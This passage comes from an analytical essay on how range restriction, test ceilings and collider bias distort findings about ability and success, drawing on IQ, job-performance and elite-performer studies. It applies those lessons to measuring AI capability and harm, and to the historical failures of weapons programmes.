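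This formula corrects for direct range restriction, in which people got into the sample on their test score alone. It also assumes that the relationship is linear and that the points scatter equally widely around the line at every level of ability. In effect, it extends the slope among the top 2% to everyone else. A corrected correlation of 0.50 therefore can't show that ability matters as much at the top as elsewhere, unless a separate sample of the whole population gives about the same correlation. Even then, it is simpler to compare the slopes in the two samples.

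The correction also magnifies random error. With 100 people in the top group, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.19 runs from about −0.01 to 0.37. After correction, it runs from about −0.02 to 0.77, which is consistent with anything from a plateau to a very strong relationship.

Splitting a full sample into bands causes the same problem. In *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) calculated separate correlations for people with IQs below 92, from 92 to 108 and above 108. The correlations between IQ and personal income were −0.04, 0.01 and 0.08, and they warned that banding tends to lower them. The size of the reduction depends on the band. If the population correlation is 0.30 and the relationship is linear, the formula gives about 0.16 in each outer band but only 0.09 in the narrow middle one. Someone who didn't know this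 might conclude that intelligence matters least for average people.

### The far right tail

Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, describe an extreme form of the problem in research on expertise. A study can miss real differences among experts if it includes too few people from the very top of the ability range, or if its experts are all about equally good. They cite a study of 90 chess players rated between 1,311 and 2,387. Grandmasters are rated above 2,500, and the top ten players in 2019 averaged 2,789, so the sample included nobody close to the best.

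Their main evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). Since 1971 it has followed people who did exceptionally well at age 12 or 13 on the SAT, a college entrance test designed for people about five years older. Kell and Wai compared three cohorts. The last row of the table adds a separate group, from Duke University's Talent Identification Program, that *When Lightning Strikes Twice* describes as equally gifted. Lubinski and Benbow report this group's results next to those of the third SMPY cohort in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021).

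| Group | People | Age at last survey | Doctorate | Publication | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPY, top 1% | 1,383 | about 53 | 24% | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| SMPY, top 0.5% | 592 | about 48 | 31.4% | 32.2% | 12.6% |
| SMPY, top 0.01% | 320 | about 38 | 44% | 24% | 15% |
| Duke, top 0.01% | 259 | about 40 | 37% | 39% | 9% |

Only about 1% of Americans hold a patent, so all four groups did remarkably well. In the SMPY cohorts, the share of people with a patent rises at both steps, but the share with a peer-reviewed publication rises from 21.2% to 32.2% and then falls to 24%. Age could explain the drop, because the top cohort was about ten years younger than the middle one at the last survey. Some of its members will have published or patented something since, but we can't tell how many without surveying all three cohorts at the same age.

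The Duke group is another reason for caution. It had the same ability as the top SMPY cohort and was about the same age, yet its publication rate was 15 percentage points higher and its patent rate 6 points lower. If we pool the two groups, about 12% of people in the top 0.01% had a patent and 31% had a publication, almost the same as in the top 0.5%. The case for a continued rise on these two outcomes therefore depends on the age gap between the pooled group and the top 0.5%. Doctorates are a fairer test because most people who get one have it by their mid-thirties. In the pooled group, 41% had a doctorate, compared with 31% of the top 0.5%.

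The jump in patents between the first two cohorts is also suspiciously large. The minimum SAT mathematics score was 390 for the first cohort, 500 for the second and 700 for the third. Patents more than doubled between the first and second cohorts, a step of 110 points, but rose by only a fifth between the second and third, a step of 200. A flattening curve could explain this pattern, but so could differences between the cohorts in age or recruitment. People could also qualify on their verbal score alone, so the cohorts are not strictly ranked by general ability. The head counts are uncertain too, since *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) counts 1,650 people in the first two cohorts, while Kell and Wai's figures add up to 1,975.

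Lubinski and Benbow made a finer comparison by dividing more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their SAT scores at 13 and looking at their careers more than 25 years later. The top quarter was more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a publication, a patent or a very high income. In one published analysis of the top 1%, 13.2% of the top quarter had patents, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. The later cohorts, which had higher cut-offs, are probably over-represented in the top quarter, so the comparison doesn't remove every difference between cohorts. It is still good evidence that ability keeps mattering well inside the top 1%, and it is consistent with the results of the large tests for a plateau.

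Kell and Wai's other example is weaker. They found that 41% of US senators had attended an elite college or university, compared with 20.6% of House members, and treated attendance as a rough sign of ability. But elite schools also provide contacts and prestige, which help a political career regardless of ability. And like the Swedish earnings study, this comparison groups people by success rather than ability.

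### When the correction is too large

For two decades, the standard figure for the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traced how that figure was calculated. The average correlation in the original studies, which used a US government aptitude test, was 0.28. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and correcting for this unreliability raised the figure to 0.36. Correcting for range restriction, with a U of 1.5, then raised it to 0.51.

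Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but not the 1.5. Most of the studies were "concurrent", meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had hired them on other grounds, such as an interview, which narrows the range of ability only to the extent that interview results correlate with ability. If an employer hires the top 30% on a measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores falls by only about 10%, so U is 1.1. For U to reach 1.5, nearly every employer would have had to be highly selective on a measure almost identical to the test. In 264 later studies of the same test, U was 1.06.

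Some earlier reviews had estimated U from hiring rates, which assumes that employers looked only at the test. This method can overestimate U. For example, 174 US colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54 for the SAT if the colleges had used only SAT scores. The true average was 1.2.

Sackett and colleagues combined several reviews, without correcting for range restriction, and estimated the correlation at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and reports a mean observed correlation of 0.16. Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for range restriction only in "predictive" studies (which test applicants before they are hired), raised it to 0.22.

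Overcorrection explains only part of the fall from 0.51 to 0.22. Applying the old corrections to the new raw average of 0.16 gives about 0.30, so most of the fall comes from lower correlations in the raw data.

Defenders of the older estimates have replied several times, including in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023), which disputes the reasons for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Defenders argue that concurrent and predictive studies of ability tests find similar correlations, which would be surprising if only the predictive ones had much range restriction. They also argue that the U of 1.5 came from standard deviations recorded in the original samples, while the claim that restriction must have been small rests on assumptions about how employers hire. They would rather shrink the correction than drop it. Applicants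 for a particular job vary about 10% less in ability than the whole workforce does, and reducing U by 10%, to 1.35, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.46 with the old data.

*Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, the reply from Sackett's side, argues that severe restriction is uncommon in such studies, so leaving out the correction causes only a modest underestimate. The debate has since shifted to how ability tests compare with other hiring methods. In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) object that Sackett and colleagues corrected some methods for range restriction and not others, which biases the ranking.

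Part of the disagreement is about which population the corrected figure should describe. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability. They attribute this to the spread of higher education and to employers who demand degrees. Measured against today's applicants, the correction is now minimal in about 75% of cases. An employer choosing among those applicants needs no further correction. But the degree requirement itself selects for ability, and the people it kept out are missing from the data, so 0.22 is probably too low as an estimate of how much ability matters across the whole population. All of these figures were calculated on the assumption of a straight-line relationship, so they can't be used to tell whether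 the curve flattens at the top.

### Frontier models and saturated benchmarks

Comparing only frontier models, the most capable ones available, restricts the range just as studying the top 2% does. Suppose researchers measure how much 50 AI models, old and new, help people with some task. Success rises by one percentage point for each point on a composite index, the index has a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation is 0.80. Among the ten newest models, the standard deviation is only 4. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.34, and with ten models the 95% confidence interval around that runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. These results would be consistent both with capability no longer predicting usefulness and with a relationship exactly as strong as before.

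The slope is the better number to report because range restriction doesn't change its expected value, and because its confidence interval shows how imprecise an estimate from ten similar models is. In this example, the interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2 percentage points per index point, so the true effect could be zero or three times the old one. With all 50 models, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, but that estimate assumes the line stays straight at the frontier, so it is better to report both slopes.

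The difference between model generations is often easier to measure. On the Epoch index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. If researchers test five models at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level and five at GPT-5's, they should find a gap of 20 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 to 36. That is enough to rule out a plateau between the two levels, whereas the frontier comparison could rule out almost nothing with the same number of models. Both generations need the same tasks, tools and time limits. If the outcome is a count of real events, such as cyberattacks, a newer model has had less time to be involved in any, like the SMPY cohort surveyed at 38, so a rate per user per month is fairer than a total.

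Scores also vary little on a saturated benchmark, where the best models score close to the maximum, but here the cause is a ceiling on the test. Lubinski and Benbow describe the same problem, which SMPY would have faced if researchers had waited to test the participants until they were 17 or 18. Almost all would have reached the top of the scale and looked equally able.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, a model at 120 on the index gets half of them right, and the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1 for every ten index points. Between 110 and 130 on the index, the score climbs from 27% to 73%. Between 140 and 160, it climbs only from 88% to 98%. So chance matters much more near the top. If two models are two index points apart, the better one fails to get the higher score about one time in six when both are near 120, but nearly half the time when both are near 160. This added noise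 lowers the score's correlation with any real-world outcome.

The formula for range restriction can't correct for a ceiling, because it only works when scores still reflect the differences between models. A ceiling also distorts the slope. If real-world impact rises linearly with the index, each extra point on this benchmark corresponds to more than four times as much impact when the index is between 140 and 160 as when it is between 110 and 130. The remedy is a harder test, such as the SAT that SMPY gave to 13-year-olds. A composite index can also help if it includes benchmarks that the best models still often fail.

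To spot either problem, a reader can first compare the lowest and highest capability scores in the sample with the range across all models. If the paper doesn't list these scores, release dates are a rough substitute, since leading models released within a few months of each other tend to have similar scores. On a single benchmark, warning signs are top scores above about 90% and gaps between the leading models that are smaller than the margin of error.

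## Checking whether selection created the pattern

Range restriction weakens a correlation but doesn't change its direction. Another kind of selection can turn a positive correlation into a negative one, so that ability seems harmful among the most successful people. Data on AI models have similar problems, because developers choose which models to release and some incidents go unnoticed.

### How a positive correlation turns negative

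Height helps in basketball, but Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* notes that short players seem to do pretty well in today's NBA. A short player needs extraordinary skill to get into the league, while a very tall one can get in with less. Height and skill can therefore be negatively correlated among NBA players even if they are unrelated in the general population.

A place in the NBA is a "collider", a common effect of two causes. Collider bias is the false or reversed association that appears when researchers study only cases selected on both variables or on their common effect. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of physics, treats survivorship bias as one kind of collider bias. In its example, returning aircraft have damage only in certain places because planes hit elsewhere didn't survive.

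Suppose early performance X and adult performance Y each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and researchers study only the top 2% on the sum of the two. The correlation depends on how much the sum, X + Y, varies compared with the difference, X − Y. If V₊ is the variance of the sum and V₋ the variance of the difference, then:

r = (V₊ − V₋) / (V₊ + V₋)

In the whole population, V₊ is 3 and V₋ is 1, so the correlation is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Among the top 2%, the standard deviation of the sum falls to a third, so V₊ falls to a ninth, or 0.33. If both traits follow a bell curve, the selection doesn't affect the difference, so V₋ is still 1 and the correlation is (0.33 − 1) / (0.33 + 1) = −0.5.

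The people in this group all have similar totals, so those with higher early scores tend to have lower adult scores. The reversal can occur even when the sample isn't very exclusive.

| People studied, ranked by X + Y | Correlation between X and Y |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 44% | 0.00 |
| Top 10% | −0.33 |
| Top 2% | −0.50 |
| Top 0.1% | −0.66 |

### Selecting on success alone

If the researchers instead select the top 2% on adult performance alone, the correlation falls to 0.19. It can't turn negative as long as people who perform better as adults also started out better on average, across the whole range of adult performance.

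Selecting people by outcome reduces the slope more than the correlation. It cuts the slope from 0.50 to 0.07, because anyone with low ability had to do unusually well to get into the sample. Selecting people by ability leaves the slope unchanged. So reporting the slope instead of the correlation doesn't help when researchers chose the cases for their success.

### The dispute over top performers

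Güllich, Barth and colleagues reviewed 19 data sets on 34,839 adult top performers in sport, science, music and chess in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (*Science*, 2025). They found that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people, and that among the highest adult levels, peak performance is "negatively correlated with early performance".

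They also found that world-class athletes had practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes. They concluded that elite programmes shouldn't select children because they are at the very top early on. If early performance is partly a sign of ability, their second finding looks like a strong form of the plateau claim, in which the curve bends downwards.

#### "Nearly 90% different"

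The first finding mostly reflects the sizes of the groups. In the sports data, 82% of international-level juniors never reached that level as adults, and 72% of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors. In a hypothetical group of 105,000 young athletes, 1,000 compete internationally as juniors, and 180 of those do so again as adults. If those 180 make up 28% of the international-level adults, the other 463 must come from the 104,000 athletes who did not compete internationally as juniors.

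Of the 1,463 people who belong to at least one of the two elite groups, only 180 belong to both, so 88% are "different". But an elite junior has an 18% chance of becoming an elite adult, compared with about 0.4% for anyone else. The ratio of the two probabilities in this example is about 40. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and put the odds ratio at 49. Most elite adults were not elite juniors because there are so many more people outside the elite junior group.

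The measure is even less informative when the two elite groups differ in size. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties are 99% different people. Even if every one of those children became a top earner, the figure would still be 80%, because there are five times as many top earners. If the children were four times as likely as average to become top earners, it would be 97%. If childhood test scores and later earnings were unrelated, it would be just over 99%. The reported figure is close to that, but it combines a follow-up of 2,329 gifted children with a separate data set of 3.9 million people, so it is too rough to rule out a link.

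#### The negative association

The second finding comes from comparing the very best adults with those just below them. The review compares 508 world-class athletes with 420 national-class ones, and 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who didn't win. In both cases, the better group had done worse in its early years. Chess players who reached the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but their ratings at age 14 had been 62 points lower.

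Michel Nivard objected that this is collider bias. He argued, as quoted in *Selektions bias* on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative slope among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection". The computer scientist Alex Dimakis made the same objection and added the point about group sizes. The statistician Andrew Gelman shared Dimakis's critique approvingly in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies*. After a commenter complained, Gelman added that it had been unfair to slam the paper for presenting interesting data. He still suspects that selection explains much of the pattern, and doubts that the pattern reveals universal principles of how people reach the top.

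The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* develops the objection with simulations and with data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It argues that selection can make a helpful factor look useless or harmful, and can make weak positive and weak negative effects look the same. The results depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researchers define "elite".

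Güllich and colleagues considered two statistical explanations, range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time). They rejected both because the association was negative, not merely weak. This is a fair reason to reject range restriction, but they don't discuss collider bias, which produces negative associations, in the main text. They don't appear to have replied to the objection since.

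#### How well the objection fits each case

Collider bias can reverse the association only if early performance, or something closely tied to it, affects who gets into the sample. A reader of The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, commented that Güllich and colleagues selected people on both early and adult success. They did combine the early and adult high performers to calculate the overlap, but the negative association comes from comparisons among adults. Whether early performance also affected who was compared depends on the field.

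The objection fits the Nobel data well. Nominators can look at a whole career, so a strong early record probably helps a scientist get nominated. A nominee without a strong early record has usually done something remarkable later, which is also what wins the prize.

In sport, the researchers chose athletes by their adult level, but junior results may affect who is still competing as an adult. Junior stars might keep their funding and coaching despite modest adult results, while athletes with weaker junior records and the same adult results quit. The national-class group would then contain many former junior stars, and the world-class group would look like late developers by comparison. Testing this requires data on the athletes who quit.

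The objection is weakest for chess, because a place in the top ten depends on a player's current rating, regardless of their rating at 14. But the chess comparison includes only 24 players, in groups of 15 and nine. The review's effect size for slow early progress, based on the age at which players became grandmasters, is 0.56 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.4, so chance could easily explain the difference.

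#### What data would decide it

One suggestion in the comments at The Common Reader is to start with elite adults and look back at their early performance. That avoids selecting directly on early performance, but it still flattens the slope and leaves out people who quit. A better suggestion from the same discussion is to follow young performers over time. The study should include everyone who took up the activity seriously, whether or not they continued.

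The most informative test would compare the very best juniors with those just below them. If being a star at 14 makes later greatness less likely, players ranked 11th to 100th at that age should be more likely, per person, to reach the adult top ten than players ranked first to tenth. The odds ratio of 49 doesn't test this, because it compares junior stars with everybody else, including hobbyists. Widening the adult sample from the top ten to the top thousand wouldn't help much either, because both sides expect that to turn the association positive. Nivard expects it because the selection gets weaker, and Güllich and colleagues expect it because they think different things matter at the highest level.

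Even a negative result in such a study would be about early achievement and training, which only partly reflect ability. For now, the review is weak evidence that ability stops helping at the top. It is better evidence that a programme which admits only junior stars will miss most future champions.

### When luck compounds

Selecting on the outcome alone can reverse an association if the most extreme outcomes depend more on luck than moderately good ones do. Compounding luck has this effect in Denrell and Liu's 2012 model, and it may explain the plateau in Swedish earnings.

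A simpler calculation gives the same pattern. In it, skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person's result is their skill plus luck, so one more unit of skill always adds one unit to the result. Half of all people have steady careers, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half have careers where early luck compounds, which raises the standard deviation of luck to 3.

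| Result | Share of people with snowballing careers | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |

Average skill falls by almost half between results of 2 and 4, because nearly everyone with a result of 4 has had a snowballing career and a lot of luck. It rises slowly again above 4, but only about 5% of people have results that high. The average result, however, rises in a straight line with skill.

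The same reasoning applies to lists of the worst AI incidents. A mediocre model may cause the most damage because it is in a popular app, or because thousands of copies share one flaw. Even if the ten worst incidents all involved middling models, stronger models could still be more dangerous. To check, an analyst would need to calculate the average harm per user at each level of capability, including models that caused no harm.

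### Which models the public data include

Most public evidence about AI harm comes from released models. If developers hold back models that fail safety tests, release is a collider because it depends on both a model's capability and the weakness of its safeguards.

Suppose models score 1, 2 or 3 for capability, and 1, 2 or 3 for how easily users can get around their safeguards. All nine combinations are equally common, and a model's danger is the product of its two scores. A developer withholds any model whose scores add up to more than 4.

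| Capability | Average danger, all models | Share released | Average danger, released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 of 3 | 3 |

Danger rises steadily across all models but levels off among the released ones. The plateau accurately describes the released models, so an insurer who covers them would be right to use it. But it would mislead a regulator deciding which models need the test. If the regulator exempted models with a capability of 3 because of the plateau, the developer could release all of them, and the average danger of released models at that capability would double from 3 to 6.

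To avoid this mistake, an analyst also needs test results for withheld models and for earlier versions of released models that failed before the developer fixed them. Developers have these results, so a regulator may have to require them to share the data.

### Which incidents people notice

The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the chance that somebody notices each one. Suppose three generations of models cause 10, 20 and 40 incidents per million users. If more capable models leave fewer obvious traces, people might notice 60%, 30% and 15% of these. Recorded incidents would then stay at six per million users, although the true rate had quadrupled. If developers monitor their newest models more closely, though, recorded incidents will rise even if the true rate stays the same.

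Publicity can also create a collider. Journalists tend to report an incident if it is serious or involves a famous model, so the minor incidents on record mostly involve famous models. If the famous models are also the most capable, a database of news reports will make their incidents look milder on average than those of weaker models.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two samples from the same population, and the method also works for incidents. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 60 cases of misuse, outside investigators find 50, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The investigators found a third of the developer's cases, so they probably found about a third of all cases. That implies a total of about 150, of which the two searches together found only 90. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. In practice both will tend to find the obvious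 cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

A more direct check is to secretly stage misuse with each generation of models and count how often the monitors catch it. Controlled trials, such as those testing AI help with biology tasks, avoid the problem because the researchers record every participant's result.

### When precautions hide the danger

Developers have good reason to put the strongest safeguards on the most capable models, which can make capability look harmless. Suppose that, without safeguards, three models would cause 10, 30 and 90 incidents per million users. The weakest model has no safeguards, the middle one has safeguards that prevent two-thirds of incidents, and the strongest has safeguards that prevent eight-ninths. Each model then causes 10 incidents per million users. If someone concluded that capability makes no difference and removed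 the safeguards, the strongest model's rate would rise from 10 to 90.

Medical researchers call a similar problem confounding by indication. Doctors give the most powerful drugs to the sickest patients, so patients on those drugs may do no better than others even if the drugs work well.

Statistical adjustment for the strength of safeguards can help only if some highly capable models have weak safeguards, or some less capable models have strong ones. If safeguards always get stronger as capability increases, researchers can't separate the two effects using the data. They then need to test the same model on the same tasks with and without safeguards, in a setting where failures do no damage. They can also compare incident rates just before and after a developer changes a model's safeguards, if users and monitoring stay the same.

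A developer could also use this argument as an excuse, since "our precautions worked" could explain any absence of incidents. To support that explanation, the developer should show that people tried to misuse the model, that the safeguards stopped them, and that the model could have helped them otherwise. If the model fails at the harmful task even without safeguards, the absence of incidents is no evidence of how well the safeguards work.

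### Checklist

| Possible cause | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | Both variables affect who is in the sample, and the association is positive in wider samples | Follow a complete cohort, including those who quit |
| Selection on success | The study includes only winners, or only harmful incidents | Add the failures and the models that caused no incidents |
| Compounding luck | A few cases account for most of the total, and early success brings more opportunities | Compare average outcomes at each level of ability |
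| Release | The data include only models that passed a safety test | Ask for results on withheld models and earlier versions |
| Detection | Monitoring or press attention differs between models | Stage incidents and count how many the monitors catch |
| Safeguards | Stronger models have stronger safeguards | Test the same model with and without them |

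## Separating the ability to succeed from the tendency to do harm

Studies of success can largely ignore what people want, because nearly everyone who could earn more or get a doctorate would like to. But most people who could sabotage a power station don't want to, so evidence on grades and patents isn't enough to predict harm.

Harm requires ability, intent and opportunity. Opportunity means access to a target, equipment, time and accomplices, with nobody stepping in to stop the harm. In people, the three are correlated. For example, a senior chemist has a laboratory, which most people lack, but also has a career to lose, which is a reason not to do harm.

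In this invented example, intent falls with ability faster than the chance of success rises.

| Ability | People who intend harm, per million | Chance that they succeed | Harmful acts per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Middle | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| High | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |

Among people who intend harm, each step up in ability makes success five times as likely. Someone who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that ability makes people less dangerous.

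### Intelligence and offending

Real crime figures look much like that last column. *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, reports that offenders' average IQ is 8 to 10 points below that of other people, and that the correlation between IQ and crime is about −0.20.

Some of the best data on how crime varies with intelligence come from Finland. In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015) compared the army test scores of men born in 1987 with nine measures of crime from official records. Offending fell in a nearly straight line as scores rose on each part of the test. Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, gives the sample as 21,513 men and quotes the main result, that men in the bottom three of the nine score bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the top three.

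In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, Stewart-Williams describes the graphs as bending slightly at both ends. Men with the lowest scores often offended slightly less than those just above them, and the decline levelled off or slightly reversed at the top. Neither bend is strong evidence against a steady decline. On a standard nine-point scale, the top band holds about 4% of people, or some 860 of these men. If 2% of them had a felony conviction, that would be 17 men, and chance alone could easily make it 10 or 24. The bend at the bottom may be due to selection, because these scores, like those in the Finnish earnings data, leave out men who never started their service. If the army turns away many troubled young men, the low scorers who remain may be unusually law-abiding.

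Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ on Offending?*, reported a curved relationship in the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, with less offending at low and high IQs than in between. In both this study and the Finnish one, high scorers offended less than people in the middle and the very lowest scorers did not offend the most, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. If offending peaked at an IQ of 85, about five people in six would be in the range where offending falls as IQ rises, and a researcher could reasonably call the relationship either curved or mostly linear.

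Mears and Cochran tried to compare people who had similar backgrounds but different IQs. There may be very few children from poor families with very high scores, or from rich families with very low ones, so they concluded that statistical adjustment may not be able to remove the bias from social class. Some of the fall in offending at higher IQs may therefore come from a comfortable upbringing rather than from intelligence.

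### Offenders with very high IQs

The top band in the Finnish conscript study starts at an IQ of about 126, so the study provides little evidence about people far above that. In *Criminal Genius*, Oleson (2016) asked 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7, and 756 controls with an average of 115.4, which of 72 offences they had committed, ranging from abusing privileges at work to homicide. To his surprise, the high-IQ group reported more offending than the controls. For white-collar crime, the share admitting at least one offence rose by about three percentage points with each ten-point band of IQ.

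This could mean that offending rises again at very high IQs. In a review of *Criminal Genius*, Marvelli (2017) describes Oleson's suggestion that offending may be high at both ends of the IQ scale. Oleson's explanation is that very intelligent people can feel isolated and so have weaker ties to the people and institutions that keep others out of trouble.

The sample is too unusual to settle the matter. Oleson recruited the high-IQ group from a society for people in the top 0.1%, from elite universities and from prisons in the United States and Britain. Including prisoners selects people partly for having committed crimes, which is the outcome the study measures. Suppose 50 of the group's 465 members were prisoners who had all committed a serious violent offence, and 10% of the others had, the same rate as the controls. The group's overall rate would be about 20%, twice the controls' rate,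 even if intelligence made no difference. Oleson also had to estimate some IQs from education or occupation, and he surveyed the two groups seven years apart. He counted copying copyrighted material as white-collar crime.

The study shows that a high IQ doesn't rule out serious crime, but not how common such crime is among very intelligent people. Measuring that would require a sample of people recruited without regard to whether they had offended.

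### Do clever offenders get caught less often?

If more intelligent offenders are better at avoiding arrest, official records exaggerate how law-abiding intelligent people are. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found in a large US survey that offenders with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest. According to Marvelli, the high-IQ offenders Oleson studied also had lower rates of arrest, prosecution and sentencing.

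For eight types of violent offence, however, Oleson and Chappell report that the high-IQ group had more arrests than the controls but fewer convictions. One of the eight, attempted suicide, is not harm to others. A group can have more arrests per person but fewer arrests per offence. For example, someone with two arrests for 20 offences has one arrest per 10 offences, while someone with one arrest for five offences has twice that rate.

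The most direct test suggests that the link between low IQ and crime doesn't come only from less intelligent offenders being caught more often. *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) compared 13-year-olds in New Zealand who had police records with others who admitted delinquency but had no record. The two groups had similar IQs, and both scored lower than children who weren't delinquent. If detection explained the whole link, the undetected group should have scored about as well as the non-delinquents. The result may not extend to adult fraud, where careful planning probably helps more.

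Evasion probably explains part of the gap. If low-scoring offenders in Finland were 1.5 times as likely to be convicted as high-scoring ones, the true ratio of offenders would be 2.4 instead of 3.6. Evasion would explain the whole gap only if they were 3.6 times as likely to be convicted. Evasion also adds to the harm, since an offender who stays free can offend again. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

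### What ability adds once someone intends harm

To isolate the effect of ability, researchers need a group in which everyone already intends harm. Data on such groups are rare. Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending* summarises a study that comes fairly close to this, because its participants were all young offenders. Among those with strong psychopathic traits, the ones with high IQs had committed the widest variety of aggressive offences seven years later. IQ made no such difference to offending for money.

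Benmelech and Berrebi (2007), in *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, examined 148 Palestinian attackers between 2000 and 2005. The older and better-educated ones failed less often and caused more casualties. Part of the difference in casualties arose because the organisations sent these attackers to more important targets. Their lower failure rate is harder to explain that way, unless the important targets were also easier to reach. Age and education are only rough measures of ability, but the result fits the view that ability helps people achieve harmful aims much as it helps them achieve good ones.

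The same data also show that more capable people aren't always less inclined to do harm. Of the attackers, 18% had gone beyond high school, compared with 8% of the Palestinian population, so people with higher education were about 2.5 times as likely to be in the sample as those without it. The population figure comes from a 1993 survey of men aged 16 to 50, so the comparison is rough. An earlier estimate by Berrebi was higher, and the two economists think this was partly because it selected on success by leaving out attackers who had failed. We also can't tell whether educated people were more eager to volunteer or whether recruiters preferred them.

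### Aum Shinrikyo and state weapons programmes

Some groups have had intent, money and trained people and still failed. The best-documented is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project, which took several years.

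Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The cult's biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody, but its two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

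CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) describes the report's launch, where Danzig attributed much of the biological failure to a lack of "hands-on feel" for laboratory work. The programme's head had trained in a different specialism from the one he needed. Management made things worse, because leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder and shut down the programmes several times for fear of the police, even though the police were "remarkably lax".

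States with far more resources had similar problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that information and expertise don't guarantee success, which also depends on how a programme organises and manages its people. Secrecy makes this harder by keeping scientists from sharing what they know. Much of that knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and by working alongside someone who already has it. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss her later book, which compares five programmes.

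| Programme | Main organisational problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Poor coordination, repeated reorganisation, low priority | Working facilities, but no weapon that met military needs |
| Soviet Union | Rigid planning, secrecy, faked results | Large stocks, but less than the investment promised |
| Iraq | Party loyalists replaced scientists | Failure |
| South Africa | Secrecy, loyalty valued above expertise | Assassination weapons, nothing larger |
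| Aum Shinrikyo | Exaggerated progress, fear of raids, little hands-on knowledge | No known casualties from biological weapons |

A team can also lose its knowledge. Aum lost some of its practical skill when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. The US government had the same trouble in the early 2000s, when it needed a foam for its Trident missiles but many of the specialists who knew how to make it had retired.

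Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, accepts that biological weapons are hard to make but objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. The Soviet programme was still struggling by military standards in the 1980s, yet an accidental leak from one of its facilities in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. South Africa's programme counts as a failure only if its aim was mass casualties, and Hymans points out that its main task was to supply weapons for assassinations. How high the barrier appears therefore depends on which outcome counts as success, and a programme can be of no military use and still be extremely dangerous.

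These histories are good evidence that having clever people isn't enough. But the five programmes differed too much in their aims and budgets to show how much an abler team would have achieved, so they are poor evidence that ability had stopped mattering. Bleek attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a future group might be less inept.

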